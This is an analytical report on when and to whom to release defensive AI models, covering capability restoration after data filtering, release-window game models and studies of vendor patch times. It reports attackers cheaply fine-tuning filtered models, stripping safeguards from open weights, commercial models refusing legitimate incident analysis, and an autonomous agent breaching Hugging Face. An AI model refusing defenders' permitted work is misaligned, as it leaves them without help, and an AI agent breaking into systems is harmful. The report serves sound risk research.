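In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make this harder by regularly training the model in reverse on some of the removed medical documents, so that it got worse at predicting them. In a model of about a billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's predictions of such papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about twenty times as much text, but still only the length of about fifteen long novels. The reverse-trained model stayed worse at medical questions for longer, so matching the predictions didn't restore everything.

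Anyone who already has the right data can therefore rebuild the ability at very little cost, but getting the data can be much more expensive. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology documents they used for their attacks came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and that truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. This suggests that if a defensive model's training corpus is rare, it may need more protection than the model's weights. Withholding the corpus or the weights achieves less if the corpus comes from malware that anyone can download.

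O'Brien and colleagues published their models, partly because free models of similar size were already more capable, but withheld the documents they had filtered out. Maiwald and colleagues did not release their weights, data or fine-tuning code.

A developer may not have to train two models to compare one that learned from harmful data with one that didn't. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to route what a model learns about subjects such as virology and cybersecurity into removable modules. Removing a module gives roughly the model that filtering would have produced. Supporting five versions this way took a fifth as much compute as training five filtered models. A developer could publish the model without its cybersecurity module and give vetted defenders the full version, but should first check how much training an outsider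 would need to restore the missing skill.

### Computing the increment

To estimate what a release would give attackers, a developer can test three models on the same attack and defence tasks: the defensive model, the same model before it was trained on the harmful corpus, and the best model that anyone can already download. Each should have the same tools, time and computing budget. The testers should also remove any trained refusals, since an attacker with the weights would do the same.

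The defensive model's score minus the base model's score shows how much the harmful corpus added. The release decision should rest on how much release would add, which is the defensive model's score minus the free model's. These two figures can differ greatly. For example, if a company gives an unreleased frontier model a little extra training on malware, the corpus may add almost nothing, but publishing the result would give attackers all of the frontier model's capabilities.

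The example below uses invented scores for a model that finds and repairs software flaws. It includes a fourth model because an attacker could also fine-tune the free model on public exploit data.

| Model (all scores invented) | Attack tasks completed | Defence tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22% | 35% |
| Best free model | 31% | 40% |
| Best free model, cheaply fine-tuned | 36% | 47% |
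| Defensive model | 38% | 64% |

The harmful corpus added 16 points on attack (38 minus 22) and 29 on defence. A developer who saw only this comparison might well restrict the model. However, release would give attackers 7 points more than they get from the best free model, and defenders 24 more. Over the fine-tuned free model, the gains would be 2 points for attackers and 17 for defenders. On these numbers there is a good case for full openness, unless the 2 points come from a few especially dangerous tasks.

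The developer would have to look at those tasks separately, because a single average would hide high-risk capabilities. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) argues for controls on specific capabilities of this kind, such as reliably writing exploits for critical flaws, instead of on whole models.

Measuring a small difference also takes many tasks. With 200 attack tasks, the 7-point gap has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the true gap could easily be zero. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,900 tasks, or somewhat fewer if the developer compares the models task by task. The free model's score also goes out of date whenever someone publishes a better free model, so a developer who restricts a model should repeat the test to check whether the reason for the restriction still holds.

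### From test scores to real attacks

Even a carefully measured gain from harmful training data is only a difference in test scores, and some tests are poor. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard version of the biology test they used, compared with 25% for random guessing. They had to remove the questions that models could answer without reading them.

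Other tests are too easy to separate good models from better ones. De Gregorio reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model from early 2025, scored over 90% on a multiple-choice test of offensive cyber knowledge, so even a far more dangerous model could score no more than 10 points higher. Choosing the right answer about an attack is also much easier than carrying one out against an actively defended network.

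Test scores can also overstate how useful a detector is for defence. Half the articles in Grover's test were machine-written. Suppose instead that a platform receives 10,000 articles, of which only 100 are machine-written, and the detector is right 92% of the time on both kinds. It would correctly flag 92 machine-written articles but wrongly flag 792 human-written ones, so nearly nine in ten of its warnings would be false.

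For biology, Maiwald and colleagues say that their scores measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and that no existing benchmark connects the two for models like theirs. Connecting them is hard partly because an attack has several steps and a test usually covers only one. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of finding a flaw, a 20% chance of turning it into a working exploit and a 10% chance of getting the money out unnoticed. The whole attack then works 1% of the time. A model that doubles the chance of a working exploit raises this to 2%. The same model, with the same test score, does nothing for a thief who has no way of getting the money out.

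## Mathematical models of when and to whom to release

A developer who knows how much a model would help attackers still has to decide who gets it first and how long everyone else waits. Economists studied a similar decision well before language models existed, asking how long a coordinator such as CERT/CC should keep a software flaw secret while the vendor fixes it.

### The disclosure deadline

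In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), Arora, Telang and Xu model a software vendor and a planner who cares about everyone's costs. The planner announces when a flaw will become public, and the vendor then decides when to have a patch ready. The vendor pays for the patch but bears only part of its customers' losses, for example through lost sales, so without a deadline it patches later than the planner would like.

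In simplified form, the vendor chooses the patch date *t* that minimises

*C*(*t*) + *s* × *L*(*t*, *D*)

and the planner, anticipating this, chooses the deadline *D* that minimises

*C*(*t*) + *L*(*t*, *D*)

*C*(*t*) is the cost of having a patch ready by day *t*. It falls as *t* grows, because rushed work is expensive. *L*(*t*, *D*) is the customers' expected loss from attacks. It grows slowly while the flaw is secret, since only attackers who find it themselves can use it, and much faster if the flaw is public and there is still no patch. The vendor bears a share *s* of this loss, where *s* is between 0 and 1. If *s* were 1, the vendor would want what the planner wants.

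In an example with invented numbers, a patch released on day *t* costs the vendor 3,600/*t*. Customers lose 1 a day while the flaw is secret and 16 a day once it is public and unpatched, and the vendor bears a quarter of these losses. Waiting one more day saves the vendor about 3,600/*t*² in patch costs, so it waits until that saving falls to its share of a day's losses. Its share is 0.25 a day if the flaw stays secret, so it patches on day 120. If the flaw is public from the start, its share is 4 a day and it patches on day 30.

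| Policy | Patch ready | Patch cost | Customer losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret until the vendor patches | Day 120 | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Public at once | Day 30 | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Public on day 60 | Day 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |

Instant disclosure gets the fastest patch but leaves customers exposed to every attacker for a month. Secrecy avoids that exposure, but the vendor takes four months to finish the patch. With any deadline between day 30 and day 120, the vendor finishes exactly on time, because delay does it little harm until the deadline passes and much more afterward. The planner can therefore pick the best date in that range, which is day 60.

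The deadline works by threatening the vendor with losses, so it fails against a vendor that would bear few of them. If the vendor bore only 1% of the losses, it would not patch until day 150, even if the flaw were public. A 60-day deadline would then expose customers for 90 days, so the planner would do better to wait until day 150.

Later models let users and attackers make choices. According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), Choi, Fershtman and Gandal allowed for users who don't install the patch, and Canann added an attacker out for profit. The paper argues that AI undermines disclosure windows by speeding up both the rediscovery of flaws and the study of patches. Anthropic and Project Zero shortened their windows for the same reasons. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) points out that the older theory also treats the chance of finding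 a flaw as fixed, whereas a new AI model changes it.

The developer of a defensive model faces the same trade-off between giving defenders more time and the drawbacks of waiting, although withholding the model doesn't put pressure on vendors.

### Who would have the knowledge anyway

Shevlane and Dafoe set out the factors that determine whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Their framework has no equations, but later modellers have turned some of its factors into variables.

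Publication helps attackers less if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from other attackers. It also helps them less if they can't apply it, which requires coming across the work, understanding it, and supplying whatever it leaves out. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the knowledge but not to produce it. Working exploit code extends this zone to people with very little skill, and a discovery that only a handful of scientists could have made extends it to nearly all experts.

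Both questions apply to defenders too. A warning is redundant if there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology and everyone knows it. Defenders also need a fix to exist and a way to spread it. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master-key systems, which meant replacing locks by hand all over the world. Some knowledge has almost no defensive use, such as the design of a uranium centrifuge, which doesn't help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

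Defenders also differ in what they could work out for themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a company like Facebook employs many AI researchers and would probably reach the relevant insight without help. As with Grover, publication matters more to smaller defenders.

The framework covers only security and leaves out benefits such as scientific progress. It also does not weight the factors, so two people could fill it in honestly for the same model and reach opposite conclusions. It gives little guidance on how long a head start should last.

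### A race with unequal steps

*The Oracle's Gambit* models release as a game in which the developer moves first by announcing the length of the defender's head start in weeks. With no head start, the defender and the attacker get the new model at the same time. Otherwise, the defender gets it immediately and the attacker has to use the previous model until the head start ends. The developer can also withhold the new model from both for all 48 weeks of the game.

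The defender and the attacker then race over each flaw. The defender has to find it, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch to an exploit once the patch is out. The attacker can then use the exploit every week, doing less damage as more users install the patch. Each side can attempt one step a week, and its chance of success depends on the AI model it has.

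Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards. They work out each side's best move in the final week for every possible situation, then in the week before, and so on to the start. This gives the expected damage when both sides play as well as they can. They repeat the calculation for every window, and the developer picks the one with the highest value of

defender welfare − (weekly cost of delay × weeks withheld)

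Defender welfare is a negative number whose size is the expected damage plus a small penalty for each action the defender takes. One unit is the damage from a week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched.

The chances of success come from estimates for five real models, the newest of which is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's Glasswing partners received early. Its estimated weekly chance of success is 31% for finding a flaw, 31% for writing a patch, 37% for testing the patch and 26% for writing an exploit. A step with a 26% weekly chance of success takes 1/0.26, or about 3.8, weeks on average. Adding up each side's average waits shows which side tends to finish first when each works on a single flaw.

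| Models in use | Weeks until the defender ships a patch | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Both use GPT-4o | 34.7 | 39.3 |
| Both use o4-mini | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| Both use Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.0 | 14.2 |
| Both use Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Both use Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| Defender uses Mythos Preview, attacker uses Opus 4.6 | 10.2 | 11.7 |

When both sides switch from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, both get faster, but the defender falls further behind, from 1.5 weeks to 3.1. If only the defender switches, the defender goes from 1.5 weeks behind to 1.5 weeks ahead. The defender's position here depends more on the gap between the two sides' capabilities than on how capable both sides' models are.

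The full game gives the same result. As the model shared by the attacker and defender improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while defender welfare rose only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had Opus 4.6, defender welfare rose to −9.47 and attack frequency fell to 0.26.

Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to a shorter route, but their estimates support this explanation only for the newer models. With GPT-4o or o4-mini, the defender ships a patch first on average, although users still need nine weeks to install it. With Mythos Preview, much of the attacker's lead comes from the model's skill at writing exploits, which improved more than its skill at writing or testing patches. A future model that improved most at testing patches might need a shorter window.

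In a game with two flaws and a delay cost of 0.05 a week, the developer's best window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks. Defenders were 3.48 better off than under public release, and the developer's total delay cost was 1.2. To allow for uncertainty in the estimates, the team drew 150 sets of chances for each of the four steps from one model to the next. Early release to defenders was the developer's best choice in 80 to 95% of draws, and the median window ranged from 11 to 25 weeks.

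The results were most sensitive to how well the defender could write and test patches, so an early-access programme that helps only with finding flaws leaves out the work that matters most in this game. Faster installation would also help, because if users installed patches in about two weeks instead of nine, working backwards from a patch would no longer be worth the attacker's time.

### How far to trust the 80 to 95%

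The result is weaker evidence for early release to defenders than it seems, because the rules of the game already favour it. An attacker with an older model can do no more damage than one with the new model, so a window in which only the defender has the new model can only help the defender. Its only drawback is the cost of delay. Withholding the model from both sides has almost no chance of being the best option, since a 48-week window costs the developer the same and gives the defender better tools.

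The draws therefore seem to test mainly whether the new model is clearly better than the old one. This would explain why the lowest figure, 80%, is for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, whose estimates were very similar.

Nobody knows the real cost of delay, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and chose one at which the best window was neither zero nor the full length of the game. For Mythos Preview, some early release was best at every value they tried, but its length depended on the cost. They therefore present the 24 weeks as a result of their settings, not as a recommended duration.

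The capability estimates came from five language model personas, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, which read benchmark results and guessed each model's chances of success in a given week. All five ran on GPT-5.1 and could easily share the same mistake, so the spread between their answers probably understates the uncertainty. The chances were also hard to estimate because a benchmark measures how often a model completes a task, not how many attempts a team can run in a week, which might be thousands for a rich attacker.

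The defender in the game sees exactly how far the attacker has got with each flaw. Landolt and colleagues concede that this makes the defender too strong, but argue that early release would still be the best policy because its benefit comes from the capability gap. Their argument is plausible for the choice of policy but less so for the length of the window, because a real defender will spend time on flaws that no attacker was close to exploiting and may need a longer window.

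The game also has only one defender, who always gets early access, but real programmes leave most defenders out. If the chosen group maintains 30% of the software that attackers target, and the benefit shrinks in proportion, the gain falls from 3.48 to about 1.0, which is less than the 1.2 lost to the delay. A shorter early-access window might still be worthwhile.

The best window also depends on the number of flaws. Going from one flaw to two doubled it for Mythos Preview, from 12 weeks to 24. The computation grows so quickly with the number of flaws that the team could handle at most three. A real model may find thousands, and it's hard to guess what the best window would be then.

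The last assumption is that the attacker can't steal the new model and that nobody else publishes one as good before the window ends. The copying of GPT-2 and the leak of Stable Diffusion suggest that this is optimistic.

### Measuring delay for each group

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) drops the assumption that attackers have to wait for the developer to release a model. They may steal the weights, buy access through a middleman, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, or download a comparable foreign model. Defenders can look for substitutes too, though a small organisation has fewer ways to get one. Withholding a model delays only those who can't find a substitute, so Commey measures the delay separately for each group.

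The model has sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and defenders spread across many organisations. Members of each group find an adequate substitute at a constant rate *λ* per year, which makes the average wait 1/*λ* years. After *t* years, a share e^(−*λt*) of the group still has nothing comparable. The expected capability that an immediate release would have added by then is

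*q* × e^(−*λt*)

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. This puts numbers on two of Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, with *λ* for whether people would get the capability anyway and *q* for what they can do with it.

In Commey's illustrative case, *λ* is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers wait about 13 months on average for a substitute and defenders wait about 17. After a year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack one. If the model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it therefore adds more to defence than to attack.

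The main result is that withholding a model gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. A restriction meant to give defenders more time then delays them more than it delays the most dangerous attackers.

This is not enough to justify release. If defenders find substitutes faster than attackers, release helps attackers more. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, it helps attackers 3.7 times as much as defenders after a year. A model that is much more useful for attack than defence can also help attackers more, even if they would soon have found a substitute.

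A third group, opportunistic attackers, would never steal weights or pay a middleman but would use a free download. Their *λ* is close to zero, so release gives them nearly the whole capability. For many defensive models, this may be the largest harm from release.

With everything else fixed, the faster sophisticated attackers find substitutes, the better release looks, because withholding the model keeps less from them. Release may become the better choice above some rate of substitution, but severe opportunistic misuse can make it worse at every rate, and large public benefits can make it better at every rate. If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding doesn't reduce that state's capability. Withholding is then justified only if the other misuse and lasting harm it prevents outweigh what defenders lose.

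### The chance of a useful head start

Commey also calculates how likely early access is to give defenders a real head start. They have to put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do this at a rate *μ* per year and the window lasts *τ* years, the probability is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

where *λ* is the sophisticated attackers' rate. The fraction *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) is the defenders' chance of winning if the window never closes. The rest is the chance that one side has finished before it does.

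In the illustrative case, *μ* is 2.5, so defenders take about five months on average. A three-month window works 42% of the time, a six-month window 60%, a one-year window 70%, and a window that never closes only 72%. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year window works 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely adds almost nothing.

The formula fits a model that finds software flaws, where protection means installing a patch. For a fraud or malware detector, protection could mean retraining and deploying the detector. For a reversed toxicity predictor, *μ* is close to zero because most of the harm can't be repaired, so no window is likely to give a useful head start.

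### Four policies compared

To compare whole release policies, Commey also accounts for the public benefits of access, opportunistic misuse, and the lasting harm from weights that nobody can recall. The four policies are permanent control through hosting or gating, early access for defenders followed by public release, immediate open weights with built-in safeguards, and immediate open weights with minimal restrictions. Commey finds the best policy for each of 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs.

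Open weights with safeguards ranked first in 43.6% of input combinations, early access in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These figures depend on which inputs Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Permanent control ranked first in 7.7% of combinations when the input ranges were narrow and 32.3% when they were wide. In the main set, it ranked first in 2.5% of combinations in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most.

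Early access does much worse here than in *The Oracle's Gambit*, mainly because the two studies count different things. Landolt and colleagues assume that the public gains nothing from open access except avoiding the losses from delay, and that attackers can't find substitutes. Commey includes both wider public benefits and substitution, and the size of the assumed benefits affected the ranking at least as much as the speed of substitution. Someone who assumes large benefits from open models will therefore tend to get a recommendation for openness from Commey's model, but neither study can show whether that assumption is right.

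Open weights with safeguards do well even though Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers remove the safeguards without difficulty. This is because the safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse in the illustrative case, while making the model 13% less useful for defence. Both percentages are also assumptions, and whether safeguards are worth having depends largely on them.

Restrictions on a model can delay legitimate defenders while they are responding to an attack. In July 2026, after an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open model running on their own machines. Commey notes that this is one incident and not a controlled comparison.

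### A head start in numbers

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access repair 5% of the remaining flaws each week. After *n* weeks, 1,000 × 0.95ⁿ are left. The table compares this with a weekly repair rate of 1%, and with a case in which programmers introduce 20 new flaws a week.

| Weeks of early access | Left at 5% a week | Left at 1% a week | Left at 5% a week, with 20 new flaws a week |
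|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 13 | 513 | 878 | 708 |
| 20 | 358 | 818 | 615 |
| 26 | 264 | 770 | 558 |

If attackers get an equally capable model elsewhere at week 20, 358 flaws are still open, and further delay no longer hinders these attackers. The defenders repair another 95 flaws by week 26, but they could have done so just as well after a public release, and defenders outside the programme could have started work too. Week 20 is a reasonable guess, since Commey cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. An attacker could take more or less time to get an equivalent model and use it.

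Each week of delay also achieves less than the one before. Defenders repair 50 flaws in the first week, 27 in the thirteenth and 19 in the twentieth. If the developer thinks a week's delay does as much harm as leaving 25 flaws open, delay is worthwhile for 14 weeks. At a repair rate of 1%, defenders fix only 10 flaws in the first week, so by the same standard no delay is worthwhile. Slow repair therefore reduces the benefit of each extra week, even though it is a common argument for a longer window.

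This way of counting assumes that attackers exploit every open flaw as soon as they get the model. If they work more slowly, how long each flaw stays open to them also matters. At a repair rate of 5% a week, immediate release gives 20,000 flaw-weeks of exposure (1,000 divided by 0.05), and a 13-week delay cuts this by about 9,700, or nearly half. At 1% a week, the total is 100,000, and the same delay cuts it by about 12,200, or an eighth. Delay therefore prevents slightly more exposure when repair is slow, although most of the exposure remains. Now that AI lets attackers automate more of their work, the first way of counting is probably more accurate.

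The last column of the table never falls below 400, because at that point defenders repair 20 flaws a week and programmers add 20. The same figures also describe a programme with no new flaws in which 400 of the original 1,000 are in software whose maintainers have no access. Repairing those 400 would require admitting more defenders, because extending the window would not give their maintainers access.

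Repair teams don't fix a constant percentage of flaws each week, though the assumption is convenient. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models repair as a queue with a fixed capacity. A team that could fix 50 flaws a week would clear all 1,000 in 20 weeks, just as the attackers caught up. But if 60 valid new reports arrived each week, the backlog would grow to 1,130 after 13 weeks and keep growing. Overload also makes it harder to sort reports, so serious flaws wait behind trivial ones. A defensive model that finds flaws faster than people can deal with them could therefore slow the most urgent repairs.

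Faghani also simulated attacks spreading through 260 connected systems while AI found flaws eight times as fast as before. In a network with a few highly connected hubs, doubling repair capacity lowered the risk score to 0.657, while weakening the connections by 60% lowered it only to 0.828. Doing both lowered it to 0.623. The paper's abstract says that isolating systems can work better than faster repair in such networks, but faster repair worked better in these results. The exact scores mean little because the inputs are invented. Still, the result is consistent with the conclusion in *The Oracle's Gambit* that defenders with early access would gain a lot from more people and tools for writing and testing patches.

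## Studies of how fast vendors fix disclosed flaws

The deadline models assume that vendors patch a flaw sooner when it is public or soon will be, and researchers have tested this assumption on records of real flaws. The results matter for AI models because a developer who announces a release date also sets a kind of deadline for everyone whose software the model can attack.

### The 2010 vendor study

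The best-known test is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which Arora and Telang, two of the economists behind the deadline model, wrote with two colleagues. It used records of 420 flaws from 2000 to 2003, taken from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website where people posted flaws publicly. One flaw often affects several vendors' products, so the study covered 1,429 pairs of a flaw and a vendor.

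The team used a hazard model because some vendors still had no patch when the records ended, and some flaws started out private and became public partway through. Comparing average patch times would have been misleading in these cases. For each day that a vendor still has no patch, the model estimates the chance that one comes out that day, and how that chance changes with circumstances such as whether the flaw is public. The model also uses data from vendors that never patch, counting each recorded day as a day without a patch.

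Publishing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to patch it on any given day. A hypothetical vendor with a 1% daily chance of patching a secret flaw would have a nearly 2.5% chance after publication, and the average wait for a patch would fall from 100 days to a little over 40. The team estimated that instant publication brought the patch forward by 35 days on average. An earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), estimated almost 29 days.

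Open-source vendors patched flaws faster than closed-source vendors, and vendors patched severe flaws sooner. They were also faster with flaws that CERT/CC had handled, perhaps because CERT/CC had better contacts with vendors.

CERT/CC's 45-day rule was in force for almost all of this period, so a vendor with a private report from CERT/CC already had a deadline. The study mostly compares immediate publication with publication after a short delay, and it may understate the difference between publication and lasting secrecy.

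In *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) used a similar kind of model and found that vendors also patched faster under legislative pressure.

### A reanalysis that seems to disagree

Arora and colleagues checked their result on a second public dataset and shared their data. The Shape of Code blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed what was presumably this second dataset. It attributes the data to the US National Vulnerability Database, and its model includes 2,081 patches, more than the 1,429 pairs in the main study.

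In the raw data, public flaws stayed unpatched longer than privately reported ones, the opposite of what you would expect from the 2010 study. The blogger thought this was because people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix those first.

The blogger then fitted a hazard model that controlled for severity and concluded that private flaws took 35% longer to patch after all, but this appears to misread the result. Private reports had an average hazard ratio of 1.35, and a ratio above 1 means that a patch is more likely on any given day, so vendors fixed private flaws faster. Open-source software had a ratio of 1.24 in the same model, which fits the 2010 finding that open-source vendors are quicker.

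The average also combines years with opposite results. For a flaw of average severity, the published coefficients imply a ratio for private reports of about 2.8 in 2001, 1.4 in 2002 and 0.7 in 2003, which means that by 2003 vendors were patching public flaws faster. Vendors seem unlikely to have changed their habits so much in two years, and a change in which flaws people chose to publish seems at least as likely. The model also fits the data poorly, as the blogger acknowledged, so it is weak evidence for either side.

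### How selection can reverse the answer

Suppose publishing a flaw always brings its patch forward by ten days, so that vendors fix severe flaws in 30 days if the flaws are private and 20 if they are public, and minor flaws in 90 days if private and 80 if public. Suppose also that 80% of private reports concern severe flaws, but only 20% of public ones do.

| | Severe flaws | Minor flaws | Average of all flaws |
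|---|---|---|---|
| Reported privately | 30 days | 90 days | 42 days |
| Published | 20 days | 80 days | 68 days |

In this example, publication speeds up every patch, yet public flaws take 26 days longer to patch on average than undisclosed ones. Adjusting for severity would correct the comparison here, but real severity scores are crude, and the people who report flaws know things that aren't recorded in any database.

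Someone may publish a flaw because the vendor has ignored them for months. Slow vendors would then be overrepresented among published flaws, and publication would seem to speed up patches less than it does. Or they may wait to publish until the vendor says a patch is nearly ready, which would make the effect seem larger than it is. A hazard model can't distinguish a patch that publication caused from one that was coming anyway.

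Patches often come out before the public advisory. *X.js* (2026), a collection of flaws in packages for the JavaScript platform Node.js, compares the dates of the two. Patches released after the advisory never made up more than 17% of a year's patches with known dates. Publishing the advisory can't have prompted the other patches, although the expectation that it would be published might have.

Only an experiment that published some flaws at random and kept others private would settle whether publication makes vendors fix flaws faster. Nobody seems to have run one, presumably because publishing unfixed flaws would put users at risk.

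### Companies that install patches

Kenna Security, which sold software for deciding what to patch first, and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that companies did not act with more urgency when exploit code came out before a patch. Their security teams took longer to deal with these flaws, even after a patch was available. Attackers got an average head start of 47 days.

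This doesn't contradict the 2010 study, because Arora and colleagues timed vendors writing patches, while Kenna and Cyentia timed companies installing them. A vendor may rush out a patch to protect its reputation, but a hospital that has to install it doesn't have that incentive and may fear that the patch will break its systems. Published exploit code also helps attackers far more than a published description of the flaw does.

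Selection is a problem here too, because flaws whose exploits come out first may more often be in products that are hard to update, or may get hasty patches that companies want to test before installing. The researchers also warned that exploit code may help defenders detect attacks, so some of the apparent increase in attacks could be an increase in detection.

Companies don't patch quickly even when there is evidence of real attacks. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days for known exploited vulnerabilities, which appears to measure the time taken to install patches rather than to write them. A release date that gets vendors to write patches may therefore do little for the people who have to install them.

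### Project Zero's deadline

Project Zero has run the longest test of a fixed disclosure window. For over a decade before the team existed, its researchers let vendors decide when a flaw would become public. Project Zero (2019) recalls that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team then gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public.

By 29 July 2025 the team had reported 2,131 flaws under its 90-day deadline and had published 95 of them without a patch, so it counts 95.5% as fixed in time. That figure includes fixes that arrived late but within a grace period. The team introduced a 14-day extension in February 2015 for vendors about to ship a fix. Since then, vendors have fixed about 85% of flaws within 90 days and another 12% during the extension. The many fixes just after day 90 suggest that vendors were working to the deadline, as the theory predicts.

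Project Zero also reports that one vendor became 40% faster at fixing flaws over seven years and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. There was no comparison group, however, and vendors may have been improving anyway as automatic updates spread. Some vendors also put Project Zero's reports ahead of reports that had no deadline, so some of the gain came from delaying work on other people's reports.

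The threat was at least credible, since by the team's count Google had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest wait was for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws that became public 216 days after Google reported them.

Security Magazine reported that from January 2020, Project Zero published details on day 90 even if the vendor had patched earlier. This rewarded quick vendors by giving their users more time to install the patch before the details came out. According to The Verge's *Google Project Zero will give a 30-day grace period*, Tim Willis of Project Zero said in 2021 that the change had not significantly affected how long vendors took to release patches. Vendors seem to have responded to the deadline itself more than to a reward for beating it.

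In July 2025 Project Zero began naming the vendor and product within about a week of each report, along with the date the deadline would expire. Willis said this would alert companies that build a supplier's code into their own products, and he did not expect it to help attackers. That expectation is less certain now. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw. Project Zero's labels, such as "Image Codecs", are vaguer than that, but an attacker could still use them to decide where to search.

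The November 2026 policy, which will cut the window to 30 days by 2028, also abolishes the grace period. Project Zero will publish on schedule without first deciding whether the flaw has been fixed, because it now reports too many flaws to negotiate over each one. Silvanovich writes that vendors expected an aggressive deadline to make them fix minor flaws before more severe ones reported by others. They also warned that vendors who can't meet a deadline may stop trying. Both objections apply to deadlines in general.

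### Fix times in 2025 and 2026

Project Zero's tables list the date it told the vendor about each flaw. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that public records seldom include this date, so the tables are among the few sources for measuring how long a vendor took to fix a flaw after learning of it.

The table below is calculated from Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*, which covers June to December 2025, and *Reporting Transparency*, which covers 2026 up to 3 November.

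| | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flaws | 38 | 107 |
| Fixed within 30 days | 8% | 21% |
| Fixed within 60 days | 26% | 43% |
| Fixed within 90 days | about 65% | 80% |
| Median time to fix | 75 days | 71 days |

The 2026 column accounts for flaws that vendors hadn't fixed yet. Vendors had fixed 57 flaws by early November, in a median of 42 days, but another 50 were still open, 21 of them for more than 60 days. Leaving out the open flaws would make 2026 look too fast compared with 2025. Counting them as "not fixed so far", as in a hazard model, raises the median to about 71 days.

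More flaws now get a quick fix, partly because the team examined different products. Of the 19 flaws fixed within 30 days in 2026, 12 were in open-source code such as the Linux kernel and the font library FreeType, and the 2025 list contains little open-source code. Microsoft does seem to have become faster. It took 75 to 103 days to fix each of twelve Windows flaws in 2025, and 8 and 19 days to fix two in 2026, but two flaws are too few to be sure.

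At these speeds, vendors would have missed a 60-day deadline for more than half of the 2026 flaws and a 30-day deadline for nearly four in five. They will probably be faster once the shorter deadlines apply, because they may now be taking longer than they need. How much faster won't be clear until after the window shrinks in February 2027.

Six of the 2026 flaws had passed their deadline without a fix, and five of those were in Google's own products, Android or Pixel phones. Publication evidently doesn't guarantee a prompt fix, even when the people setting the deadline work for the vendor.

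The tables also have a column for the date when the first known user's device was protected, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 flaws fixed in 2026. So it's impossible to tell from the tables whether naming products early has achieved its purpose of getting fixes to users sooner.

### Fix times under the flood of AI reports

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examined a decade of public records, including the timelines of about 1,400 coordinated disclosures, for signs that AI tools were overwhelming vendors and slowing fixes. The number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, but the time from report to fix did not change noticeably. For Google's Chrome browser, the median fell from 50 days to between 36 and 45. Reports credited to AI took 16 to 26 days, possibly because AI tools often supply a working demonstration of the flaw.

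Mosk likewise found that firms with early access to Mythos Preview fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

The backlog of unfixed flaws could be growing even if fix times are stable. A flaw usually enters the public record only once someone has fixed it or a deadline has passed, so reports still waiting in a maintainer's inbox aren't counted. The same bias made the 2026 median look like 42 days. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws that AI developers had reported to them in bulk.

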